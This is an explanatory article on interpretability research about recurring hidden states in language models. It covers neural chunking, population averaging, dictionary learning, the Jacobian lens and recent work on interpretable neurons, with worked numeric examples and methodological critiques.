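# Recurring internal states in language models and the concepts they track

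## What it means for an internal state to recur

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret just by reading them. Interpretability research tries to find structure in these numbers. One kind of structure is recurrence. When the same word, grammatical category or kind of task comes up again, these numbers often form a pattern similar to the earlier one. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) developed a family of methods based on this observation and tested them on networks of several designs. In this work, "concept" loosely means whatever the compared inputs have in common, such as a word like "cheese", a part of speech or the plot of a story.

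### One sentence through a model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It might cut the sentence "Cheese lovers buy cheese." into five tokens, the four words and the full stop. The capitalized "Cheese" and the lower-case "cheese" are different tokens, so at this stage nothing marks them as the same word. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes the five lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, the Meta model that Wu and colleagues used for most of their large-model work, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers.

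A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token, and each number is a coordinate. (Wu and colleagues call the coordinates "neurons", but other researchers usually use that word for a different part of the transformer.) If the embeddings count as layer 0, the five tokens give 165 hidden states, which contain about 676,000 numbers in total.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer changes a hidden state by adding to it:

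new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention step brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens. The feed-forward step then works on each token's state separately. Each step adds its output to the hidden state, so interpretability researchers often call the running total the residual stream, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token; *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the full equations. The model therefore has to predict what people buy from the last hidden state at "buy". Two late-layer states can resemble each other because the same word has just occurred or because the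 same word is likely to come next.

We can picture a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, as a point in a space with one axis per number. Two states with similar numbers are then nearby points. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) explains this convention for philosophers.

### How different architectures carry information forward

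Llama-3 is a decoder transformer, so each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The state at the first "Cheese" would be the same whatever followed, while the state at the second can include information from "lovers" and "buy". The model keeps information about all earlier tokens available at every layer instead of compressing it into a fixed-size summary, so the memory it needs grows with the text.

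An encoder-decoder model has two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, each input token attends to tokens on both sides. The decoder produces the output token by token, attending to its own earlier output and to the encoder's final states. Given the full example sentence, an encoder computes a state for the first "Cheese" that depends on the later words "buy cheese". Wu and colleagues examined the encoder of T5-small, a Google model whose hidden states have 512 coordinates.

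A simple recurrent neural network (RNN) has no attention. It processes one symbol at a time and keeps a single hidden state, which it overwrites at every step. In the version that Wu and colleagues trained, the update is

h_n = W [x_n ; h_(n−1)] + b

To compute its new hidden state, the network joins the code for the current symbol, x_n, to the previous hidden state, multiplies the combined list by a matrix of learned weights W and adds a learned constant b. A second matrix turns the symbol and the new hidden state into scores for the next symbol. The hidden state of the basic network has 12 coordinates, so whatever the network retains of the past has to fit into those 12 numbers.

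*RWKV* (2023), by Bo Peng and colleagues, introduced a recurrent design of the same name that developers can train in parallel, like a transformer. Each RWKV block has two parts, time-mixing and channel-mixing. Time-mixing fills the role of attention in a transformer, according to *A Survey of RWKV* (2024). It keeps a running weighted average of the inputs so far, in which older tokens fade at a learned rate and the current token gets extra weight. Channel-mixing then recombines the coordinates of each token's vector separately. Both parts also blend each input with the one directly before it, so the input at "buy" already contains some of "lovers".

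State-space models likewise carry a memory of fixed size from token to token. In *Mamba* (2023), Albert Gu and Tri Dao let the current input control how this memory changes. Its successor, Mamba-2, multiplies the old memory by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, then adds the new material, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes. A factor near 0 nearly erases the old memory, while a factor near 1 preserves most of it. The word "state" can refer either to this memory, which stays inside a layer, or to the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that the layer passes upward for one token (768 of them in the Mamba model that Wu and colleagues used). The two are the same list in the simple RNN but not in Mamba or RWKV.

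### Regions rather than points

A recurring state is a region of hidden-state space to which a model returns when the same concept occurs. Wu and colleagues give this a formal version, which they call a chunk. They take a subset C of the coordinates, compute the average activity on that subset over occurrences of the concept, and draw a ball around the average. A hidden state h belongs to the chunk if

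‖h_C − mean_C‖² / d ≤ Δ

where d is the total number of coordinates and Δ sets the size of the ball. Coordinates outside C may take any value, which leaves room for everything about the occasion that has nothing to do with the concept. The definition needs a companion test, though. A large enough ball would catch every "cheese" and every other word as well, so a region is informative only if unrelated inputs mostly fall outside it.

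Wu and colleagues begin by plotting the raw values of the first 50 coordinates of Llama-3's internal state across all layers for two differently tokenized occurrences of "cheese" and for "ingredient". The two "cheese" patterns look more like each other than like the "ingredient" pattern. This is slight evidence, since it compares only three words by eye, using 50 of 4,096 coordinates, but it illustrates the kind of similarity that more systematic methods are designed to detect.

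At layer 0, recurrence is trivial in a model like Llama-3 because the same token always gets the same embedding. Wu and colleagues note that detection there is usually perfect for this reason. From the first layer onward, a state is unlikely to repeat exactly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts to a decoder transformer almost surely produce different hidden states at their last token. "Almost surely" means that some parameter settings would make the two states identical, but random initialization followed by ordinary training has probability zero of reaching them. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested. Their reconstruction algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the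 hidden states of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

So the hidden state at "cheese" also encodes every word before it. States can still recur in the sense of being very close, because the theorem rules out only identical points. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts was 0.001. The proof covers only decoder transformers, so it doesn't apply to T5, RWKV or Mamba.

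Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate some of the ingredients by plain averaging. They write each hidden state as a sum of four vectors:

state = overall mean + position + context + remainder

The position vector is the average internal state at the same place in the sequence across many texts, minus the overall mean. The context vector is the average across all places in the same text, also minus the overall mean. Context vectors cluster by topic. The current word has no term of its own and its identity is mostly captured in the remainder, so anyone looking for a "cheese" state is looking in what is left after subtracting the larger averages.

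The size of the positional component varies widely between models. Song and Zhong estimate it at 0.76 to 0.84 of the size of the centered states in GPT-2, but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every embedding, while Llama models use rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens without adding anything to the hidden state. Some information about absolute position still gets into models with rotary encoding. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces part of it to one-way attention. A token's attention weights must sum to one over all tokens so far, and the third token has fewer tokens to spread them over than the hundredth. The rest comes through the hidden states, starting with the first token, which can attend only to itself. Most of the effect occurs within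 the first 25 tokens, so a word at the start of a short prompt is a poor example of how the model represents that word in general.

Longer texts may also cause a different kind of drift. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-4 Scout a text of about 131,000 tokens, made of 64 copies of one 2,048-token block, and compared the hidden states at the same token in each copy. The states became less similar with each layer, though the ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same. Huber and colleagues attribute the drift to position alone, which is doubtful because rotary encoding depends on relative distance. If later copies could attend to earlier ones, the copies also differed in context.

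### Sparse autoencoders

A better-known way to describe hidden states than by regions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), with which Wu and colleagues compare their own tool. An SAE is a small additional network that researchers train on hidden states from a finished model. Its first half converts a hidden state into activation levels for a much larger set of features, and is trained to keep only a few of them active at once. Its second half rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the active features' fixed directions, each weighted by its feature's level. Researchers use SAEs because single coordinates and neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, whereas an SAE feature more often responds to one. Several features can be active at the same token, such as one for "cheese" and another for "recipe", and their contributions add. By contrast, a hidden state either belongs to a recurring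 state or doesn't, depending on whether it lies close enough to a stored average on the chosen coordinates.

### The reflection hypothesis

Wu and colleagues expect such regions because of what they call the reflection hypothesis, the idea that a well-trained network should show "trajectories of neural computation that mirror the structure of its training data". Text is full of recurring parts, from letter groups to phrases and sentence patterns. A network that learns to predict text has to exploit those parts, so its activity should return to similar patterns when they recur.

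The idea comes from the psychology of chunking. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold only about seven items in immediate memory, but that an item may be a single letter or a whole familiar word. William Chase and Herbert Simon extended the idea to chess in 1973, arguing that strong players remember a position as a handful of familiar groups of pieces. On this account, people cope with large amounts of sensory input by dividing it into familiar units. Wu and colleagues apply this idea both to the network, whose activity should contain recurring units because its data do, and to the researcher, who can then make sense of that activity by dividing it into those units.

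"Mirror" is a vague word, and a weak form of the hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because any network that gets repetitive input will show some repetition in its internal activity. Wu and colleagues found more regularity in the activity of untrained RNNs than in that of trained ones, and suggest that training adds states that the network uses to tell contexts apart. The interesting part of the hypothesis is therefore the match between particular states and particular concepts.

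Even a good match could be a coincidence, or a by-product of some other structure that actually produces the behavior. Williams points out that structural correspondences are easy to find, because with enough freedom in the mapping, almost anything corresponds to almost anything. He holds that a correspondence grounds representation only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. Wu and colleagues seem to have softened their wording on this point. The first version of their work, *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), describes networks as reflecting regularities "by encoding these patterns"; the later version drops the phrase. Accordingly, saying that a state "tracks" a concept means that the state occurs when the concept does. Experiments that insert or remove the state are needed to test whether the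 model uses it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The most modest claim is that a single model returns to similar hidden states when the same concept occurs. To support it, a researcher needs to record the model's hidden states at many occurrences of a concept, fit a region to some of those states, and check on new text that the region contains the states for that concept and excludes those for different concepts.

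A broader claim is that internal states recur in every architecture tested. In a plain-language summary of their study, Wu and colleagues report recurring states "across diverse architectures". Finding them in Llama-3 is little evidence for this by itself, because a model that can access every earlier token might behave quite differently from one that compresses the past into a fixed memory. Each architecture needs its own test, and positive results in a few don't establish that states recur in untested ones.

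The strongest claim is that different models have the same states, up to a translation between their coordinates. The translation is necessary because coordinate 17 in one model need not correspond to coordinate 17 in another. Models differ in how many coordinates they have, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that the residual stream has no preferred orientation before training, so two separately trained models can settle into different ones. Wu and colleagues cite the hypothesis that models converge on one representation as part of their motivation. However, their word-detection tests fit a separate set of regions for each model, and would succeed equally well if no two models arranged their concepts alike. Llama-3 could place "cheese" next to "cake" and Mamba could place it next to "wine", and both would still return reliably to their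 own "cheese" region. A test of shared states has to fit a translation between two models on some concepts and then check whether it works on others.

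## How recurring states are found

All three claims depend on locating a state among thousands of numbers. Wu and colleagues developed three methods for different conditions. Discrete sequence chunking suits networks with few coordinates, population averaging suits larger networks when the researcher knows where a concept occurs, and unsupervised chunk discovery needs no information about concepts. A fourth method from separate work, the Jacobian lens, starts from a state's effect on the output instead of its similarity to other states. Any of the four can produce a convincing pattern where there is little to find, so judging a result requires knowing what the method computes.

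### Turning a small network's activity into strings

The simplest case is a 12-unit recurrent network that Wu and colleagues trained to predict the next letter of a sequence in which ABCD alternates with runs of 1 to 20 Es. Each of the network's 12 coordinates takes a new value at every letter. Discrete sequence chunking clusters each coordinate's values separately and replaces each value with the number of the nearest cluster. The 12 cluster numbers at each letter, written side by side, form a string that represents the whole state. The digits in the published examples run from 0 to 4, which implies five clusters per coordinate. These digits are only labels, and their order has no meaning.

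Matching the strings to the letters gives a lookup table. These are nine of the 16 rows that Wu and colleagues print:

| State of the network | Letter being read |
|---|---|
| 221103343111 | A |
| 213211131132 | B |
| 144304324321 | C |
| 040322404444 | D |
| 300000000020 | E |
| 021340200433 | E |
| 032410212204 | E |
| 032010212204 | E |
| 032010212202 | E |

A, B, C and D each have one of the table's 16 states, and E has the other 12. With such a table, Wu and colleagues could recover the letters of a test sequence from the strings with perfect accuracy.

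This accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds. The update rule feeds the code for the current letter directly into the new hidden state, so the state would carry some trace of the letter even if the network had learned nothing. The data also make a neat match likely for B, C and D, because B always follows A, C always follows B and D always follows C, so each always has the same recent past. A is a better test because it can follow any number of Es from 1 to 20, and it still has only one string in the table.

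Wu and colleagues presume that the many E states distinguish Es in different contexts. Distinguishing them would help the network predict its training data. If all run lengths from 1 to 20 are equally likely, the probability that A comes next after j Es is 1/(21 − j), which is 1 in 20 after the first E, 1 in 11 after the tenth and a certainty after the twentieth. To predict well, the network has to keep some count of the Es, which it couldn't do with a single E state.

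Some of the variety may come from the clustering, though. The strings 032410212204 and 032010212204 differ in one digit, which can happen when a coordinate near the border between two clusters changes slightly. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues found more recurring chunks than the sequence had words. They suggest that the network may have several chunks for the same word, or that they may have used too many clusters.

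The second stage treats the series of strings like text. It starts with a vocabulary of all the distinct strings, counts how often each pair of neighbors occurs, and merges the most frequent pairs above a threshold into new vocabulary items. It then divides the series again using the larger vocabulary and repeats the process. Many tokenizers build their vocabularies in much the same way. In the ABCD network, the strings for A and B can merge, as can those for C and D, and the two pairs can then merge into a chunk that covers four successive states.

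The method never merges the most frequent state with any other, to keep the background out of the chunks. But the published pseudocode exempts only that one state, and the network has many states for E. At least one E always follows D. If the network responds to that first E in the same way each time, the resulting state will follow the state for D as regularly as the state for D follows the state for C. The method could then produce a chunk for "ABCD and one E", because it merges states that frequently occur next to each other, whether or not the experimenter thinks of them as one word.

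Wu and colleagues also used the method to study nested data. Starting from the letters A to D, they built new words by joining pairs of existing ones over several rounds, then scattered the words among repeats of the letter E. They trained a separate network for each number of rounds. With more rounds, they found more chunks in the network's activity and could divide it into longer pieces. This fits the reflection hypothesis, but extra rounds add words as well as levels of nesting, so the larger vocabulary alone could explain the additional chunks.

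The method doesn't scale to large models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the computation needed to cluster every coordinate, but requiring strings to match exactly would also be a problem. If each coordinate fell in its usual cluster 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, a 12-digit string would repeat exactly about 99 percent of the time, but a 4,096-digit string would do so less than 2 percent of the time.

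### Averaging over known occurrences

Population averaging works despite small differences, but the researcher has to specify where the concept occurs. To find a state for "cheese" in Llama-3, a researcher marks every occurrence of the word in a training text and records the hidden state at the word's last token. The researcher then carries out a four-step calculation separately for each layer.

First, average each coordinate i over the n occurrences:

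mean_i = (h_(i,1) + h_(i,2) + … + h_(i,n)) / n

Second, keep only the coordinates that stay close to their average at every occurrence j. These form the subset C:

|h_(i,j) − mean_i| ≤ tolerance, for every j

Third, set the radius Δ to the largest deviation among the occurrences, measured on the subset:

Δ = largest value of ‖h_(C,j) − mean_C‖² / d

The fourth step is the membership test from the definition of a chunk. A new hidden state counts as an instance of the concept if its deviation from the mean, measured the same way, is at most Δ.

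Suppose a model has only three coordinates and the word occurs three times, with the hidden states (1.0, 0.2, −0.5), (1.1, 0.9, −0.4) and (0.9, −0.5, −0.6). The mean is (1.0, 0.2, −0.5). The first and third coordinates stay within 0.1 of their means, while the second differs from its mean by up to 0.7. A tolerance of 0.2 therefore keeps coordinates 1 and 3. On those two, the second and third occurrences each have a squared distance from the mean of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the radius is 0.02/3, or about 0.0067.

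For a new state at (1.05, −2, −0.45), the squared distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, or 0.0017 after dividing by three, so the state is inside. Its extreme second coordinate has no effect. For another new state at (0.3, 0.1, −0.5), the squared distance is 0.7² = 0.49, or 0.163 after dividing by three, so the state is outside.

Changing the tolerance can reverse these results. With a tolerance of 0.8, all three coordinates qualify and the radius grows to 0.51/3 = 0.17. The state (0.3, 0.1, −0.5) is now inside the radius, at a distance of 0.167, and (1.05, −2, −0.45) is outside, at about 1.6. With a tolerance of 0.05, no coordinate qualifies, so every distance and the radius are zero, and the test accepts any state.

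Wu and colleagues try 40 tolerances for each concept, starting at 2 and multiplying by 0.8 each time, down to about 0.0003. They choose the tolerance with the best combination of true positives (occurrences that the test detects) and false positives (other tokens that it accepts) on the training text.

Dividing by d doesn't affect any of this, because the division appears on both sides of the comparison. It does affect how to read a published radius. Since d counts all coordinates, not just those in the subset, a small Δ may mean that the states are very similar or that the subset is small.

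The same procedure works for other positions and for longer patterns. Averaging the states one or two tokens after "cheese" gives a pattern for having recently read the word, and averaging the states before it gives a pattern for the word being about to appear. In the small recurrent networks, Wu and colleagues averaged stretches of four successive states wherever ABCD occurred, which gives a template of 48 numbers for a 12-unit network. When they placed ABCD among random Es, Fs and Gs, the activity stayed close to the template during ABCD and moved far from it elsewhere, so a single threshold could separate ABCD from the rest.

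### When a detection is informative

The radius is the largest deviation found in training, so every training occurrence lies inside the ball. This would be true even if the "concept" were ten tokens picked at random. The 100 percent true-positive rate on the training text is therefore uninformative, and the choice among the 40 tolerances depends entirely on false positives. The false-positive rate in training is also somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of 40 attempts. Evidence that the region tracks a concept has to come from text that was not used to fit it.

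New occurrences should sometimes fall outside the radius. If a researcher fixed the center and the subset in advance and used the n training occurrences only to set the radius, a new occurrence of the same kind would have at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of lying farther out than all of them, or 5 percent for 19 occurrences. In practice the training occurrences also determine the center and the subset, which fit them better than new ones, so the method will usually miss a larger share of new occurrences. Held-out text on the same subject is also an easier test than text on a different subject, because it shares much of the training text's context as well as the word.

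When a word is rare, a region with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong in most of its detections. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens might contain "cheese" five times. If a region detects all five but also accepts 1 percent of the other tokens, it will produce about ten false alarms, so about two-thirds of its detections will be wrong.

Wu and colleagues justify the averaging step with the strong law of large numbers, which implies that the average approaches a true mean as occurrences accumulate. But the law would hold even if no recurring state existed. For example, if a coordinate is always near 1 when "bank" refers to a river and near −1 when it refers to money, its average over equal numbers of both approaches 0, a value the coordinate never takes. A strict tolerance would drop this coordinate and keep whatever the two senses share. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging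 works less well when a network has several states for one concept.

Extra occurrences make the average more precise, but a coordinate stays in the subset only if it passes at every occurrence, so a single odd one can remove it. For a fixed center and subset, extra occurrences can enlarge the radius but never shrink it. The most unusual occurrence in the training text therefore has a large influence on the final region.

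A more basic weakness is that the second step measures how much a coordinate varies within the concept but doesn't compare this with how much it varies across other tokens. If a fourth coordinate in the example above had the value 0.5 at every token in the language, it would qualify as part of the "cheese" subset. This wouldn't affect detection, because the coordinate would add nothing to any distance, but it would inflate the count of coordinates that supposedly encode "cheese". It could also make the results of an experiment that sets the whole subset to zero misleading, because the model's computation may depend on that constant value for other purposes. Dividing the variation within the concept by the variation across all tokens would remove such coordinates.

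### A dictionary without labels

Unsupervised chunk discovery starts with a collection of hidden states from one layer and no information about which concepts they involve. It learns a dictionary of K vectors, each as long as a hidden state. For Llama-3, Wu and colleagues learned 2,000 vectors per layer from the sentences of Jane Austen's *Emma*. Training minimizes the loss

L = −(1/M) × sum over the M states of [ highest cosine similarity between the state and any dictionary vector ]

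Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the state (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 to the dictionary vector (1, 0) and 0.8 to (0, 1). The loss uses only the higher similarity, 0.8, so training turns (0, 1) slightly toward (3, 4) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged. A vector that is the best match for many states ends up pointing in a direction between theirs.

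The loss is low when each state points in nearly the same direction as one of the dictionary vectors. It ignores length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) count as the same pattern. It doesn't reward dictionary vectors for matching concepts a person would recognize or penalize them for being nearly identical to each other. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method assigns each state to a single dictionary vector.

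The results also don't quite fit the formal definition of a chunk as a ball on a subset of coordinates. The dictionary vectors use all coordinates and have no radius, and every state is matched to its most similar vector, however poor the match. To say that a dictionary entry "occurs" at a token, a researcher needs to set a minimum similarity or show that the states matched to that entry have something else in common.

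Wu and colleagues report that at layer 10 of Llama-3, the similarity between a state and its best match is concentrated around 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, so the matching vector accounts for only a quarter of the state's squared length. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they describe a sharp peak near 1, which they attribute to predictable tokens such as start and end markers. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile if they cover the same states. If the second is right, the average score reflects those markers more than ordinary words.

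They also varied K from 500 to 8,000 at an early, a middle and a late layer, and found that larger dictionaries didn't consistently lower the loss. They take this as a sign of stability. But on the training data, the best possible loss can't get worse as K increases, since a larger dictionary could contain the smaller one plus some extra entries. A flat result may therefore mean that training fails to make good use of the extra entries, so it doesn't establish that 500 are enough to describe the layer.

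### When all states point roughly the same way

Cosine similarity is easy to interpret only if unrelated states point in unrelated directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.5 would indicate a strong match. Hidden states may be spread much less evenly. If they share a large common component, they lie in a narrow cone, a condition researchers call anisotropy.

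A shared component can make otherwise unrelated hidden states look very similar. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, with the individual vectors at right angles to the shared vector and to each other. The dot product of any two states is then 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine similarity is 0.9. If a dictionary contained only the shared vector, that vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with every state and would not distinguish between them. Subtracting the shared vector reduces the similarity between any two states to 0.

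Wu and colleagues' loss compares raw hidden states without this subtraction. To interpret their figure of 0.5, we therefore need to know the average similarity between unrelated tokens at the same layer. That figure would be impressive if the average were 0.02, but almost meaningless if it were 0.45.

Some of their observations count against an extreme version of the problem, in which all of layer 10 lies in a narrow cone. In that case, dictionary vectors that had learned to match its states would be similar to all of them. They found instead that most states have one dominant dictionary vector and low similarity to the others. They also plotted two dictionary vectors alongside matching states and randomly selected non-matching ones, and the random states looked clearly different. The first observation isn't conclusive, because vectors that training never moved from a random starting point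 would also have low similarity to everything. The second rests on two examples.

Population averaging avoids this problem because adding the same vector to every state shifts the average by that vector and leaves all the distances unchanged.

### The J-lens: from a state to the words it favors

The methods so far group similar states. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead links a state to words that the state makes the model more likely to produce. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a Transformer Circuits Thread study of Anthropic's Claude models.

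A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of a final-layer state per small change in one coordinate of an earlier state. The earlier state belongs to layer l and token t, and the final-layer state belongs to the same token or a later one, t′. The researchers computed these tables for 1,000 prompts that resembled the model's training text, and averaged them over prompts and over pairs of positions:

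J_l = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t), for all t′ ≥ t

This leaves one square matrix per layer. To read a hidden state h, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with that matrix and then applies the model's usual output step, in which W_U is the matrix with one row per vocabulary item:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_l h ) )

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top few. Each token has its own direction in the hidden state, called its J-lens vector, which is given by the token's row of W_U · J_l.

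An older tool, the logit lens, skips the matrix J_l and applies the output step directly to an intermediate state. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates, that the later layers swap them, and that at the last layer the first favors "cheese" and the second favors "wine". For the intermediate state (0.2, 1.0), the logit lens gives "wine". The J-lens first converts the state to (1.0, 0.2) and gives "cheese", which is the word this state will promote. The researchers found that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, and that the J-lens gives readable results at earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't. The tuned lens also uses one matrix per layer, but that matrix is trained to match the model's final output. The researchers found that it tends to show the final answer early and miss intermediate steps.

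Population averaging takes the mean of hidden states at places where a concept occurs, so it captures whatever those states share, including things that don't affect the output. The J-lens instead averages the effects of hidden states on the output, over contexts chosen without regard to any concept, so it needs no labeled occurrences and can reveal a concept that is absent from the nearby text. In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top J-lens token across a range of layers. Averaging over occurrences of "orange" in a text wouldn't have included this state.

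The researchers compared the J-lens with a form of averaging. For each concept, they recorded the hidden state just before the model's answer to the request "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, which also removes any direction that all the states share. They then approximated each concept vector as a sum of up to 16 J-lens vectors with positive weights. This part contained a median of 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance, but in later swap experiments it accounted for most of the change in which item the model named. Most of what averaging picks up about a concept therefore lies outside the directions that the J-lens links to words. Wu and colleagues instead use many occurrences in running text and a subset of the coordinates, so the exact percentage may not apply to their method.

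The J-lens has several limits. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. If a tokenizer splits "cheesecake" into two pieces, the basic lens has no direction for the whole word, whereas population averaging can use the last piece. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, and in the last few layers they switch to the predicted next token. The method also describes the effect of a small change in an average context, so a large change in a particular context may have a different effect. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, many different combinations of J-lens vectors can add up to the same state.

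As with the unsupervised dictionary, some word always ranks first in the readout. The citrus example is still informative because the target concepts almost never appeared there when the model was not told to think of something.

### The choice of axes

Discrete sequence chunking clusters each coordinate separately, and population averaging selects coordinates one by one, so both treat single coordinates as meaningful. This would be unwise if the axes of the hidden-state space were arbitrary.

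Suppose a concept occurs three times in a model with two coordinates, with the states (1, 0.7), (1, 0) and (1, −0.7). With a tolerance of 0.2, population averaging keeps the first coordinate, which is constant, and drops the second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees doesn't change the distances between the states, so the pattern is just as tight. But both coordinates now vary by about 0.5 around their means, so the method keeps neither. It misses the pattern because the direction in which the states are constant no longer lies along an axis.

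The axes of the 12-unit network's hidden state are arbitrary. Because the network's update is linear, rotating the hidden state and adjusting the weight matrices to compensate would give a network with identical predictions, but clustering would produce a different lookup table. In theory, the axes of a transformer's residual stream are similarly arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* explains that mathematical accounts of the architecture imply that the stream's individual coordinates should be no more likely to encode information than random directions.

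In practice, some coordinates in trained transformers do stand out. Anthropic researchers tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer, a training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for every parameter. They ruled out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes. The objection to coordinate-based methods is therefore weaker than the theory suggests. But even if an optimizer makes some axes special, those axes may not line up with concepts like "cheese".

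One could test this directly by applying a random rotation to all the hidden states, running population averaging again and comparing the detection rates. If the rates stayed the same, the subsets of coordinates would have no special importance. If they fell, the original axes would carry information about the concepts. Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison. The other two methods don't need it, because a rotation doesn't change cosine similarities, and the matrix J_l changes with the axes so that the word scores stay the same.

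### What single neurons can show

Wu and colleagues argue for studying whole populations of neurons partly on the grounds that few individual neurons respond to a single concept. Several studies from 2026 challenge this view. They use "neuron" in its more common sense, to mean a unit in the middle of a feed-forward step. The choice-of-axes objection doesn't apply to these neurons, because each passes its input through a nonlinear function separately from the others, so rotating the axes would change what the model computes.

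*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that feed-forward neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

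The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent isn't a like-for-like comparison. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The tools and the standard of judgment still differ between the two dates, and Cammarata notes that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and car fronts was long a textbook case of unrelated concepts in one unit, but he now describes it as a detector of V-shapes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, according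 to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

Testing whether a description predicts when a neuron fires is stricter than judging whether the description sounds plausible. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A separate model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy contrast because, for a neuron that responds to cheese, most random passages have nothing to do with food. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in each pass through the model increased its loss by only 2.9 percent. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated roles.

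*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the J-lens to interpret what neurons add to the hidden state, rather than what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

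These results support the idea that a researcher can learn a lot from a network's own units without training a second network to interpret them. They don't show that a coordinate of the hidden state is equally meaningful. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. That vector can have nonzero values on any coordinate, and each coordinate accumulates contributions from many neurons across all the layers so far. A model could therefore have a neuron that responds only to cheese but no coordinate that responds mainly to cheese.

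A neuron with one clear meaning may also be a poor detector, since it can fail to activate at many occurrences of its concept. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text and found that they generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Hindustan Times reports a related worry from Nanda that someone may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee of understanding all of it, and that neurons with harmless meanings could do something harmful in combination.

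An obvious next step would be to apply population averaging to feed-forward neurons, whose axes are not arbitrary, but the selection rule would need to change first. If most neurons are nearly inactive at most tokens, as the results of Tigges and colleagues suggest, they would vary little across occurrences of "cheese", so thousands would qualify for the subset simply because they were off.

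## Words and named entities

Words are the easiest concepts to test, because anyone can check where a word occurs in a text. Wu and colleagues used population averaging on Llama-3-8B to look for states that track "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake", then extended the search to the 100 most frequent words in English. They report high detection rates, but a model that only recorded the token it had just read would also do well on many of these tests, so we need to identify the results that such a record can't explain.

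### Cheese, cake and cheesecake

For the three food words, Wu and colleagues fitted regions on one passage and tested them on another with the same theme. They counted every form of a word as the same word, regardless of capitalization, leading spaces or number of tokens.

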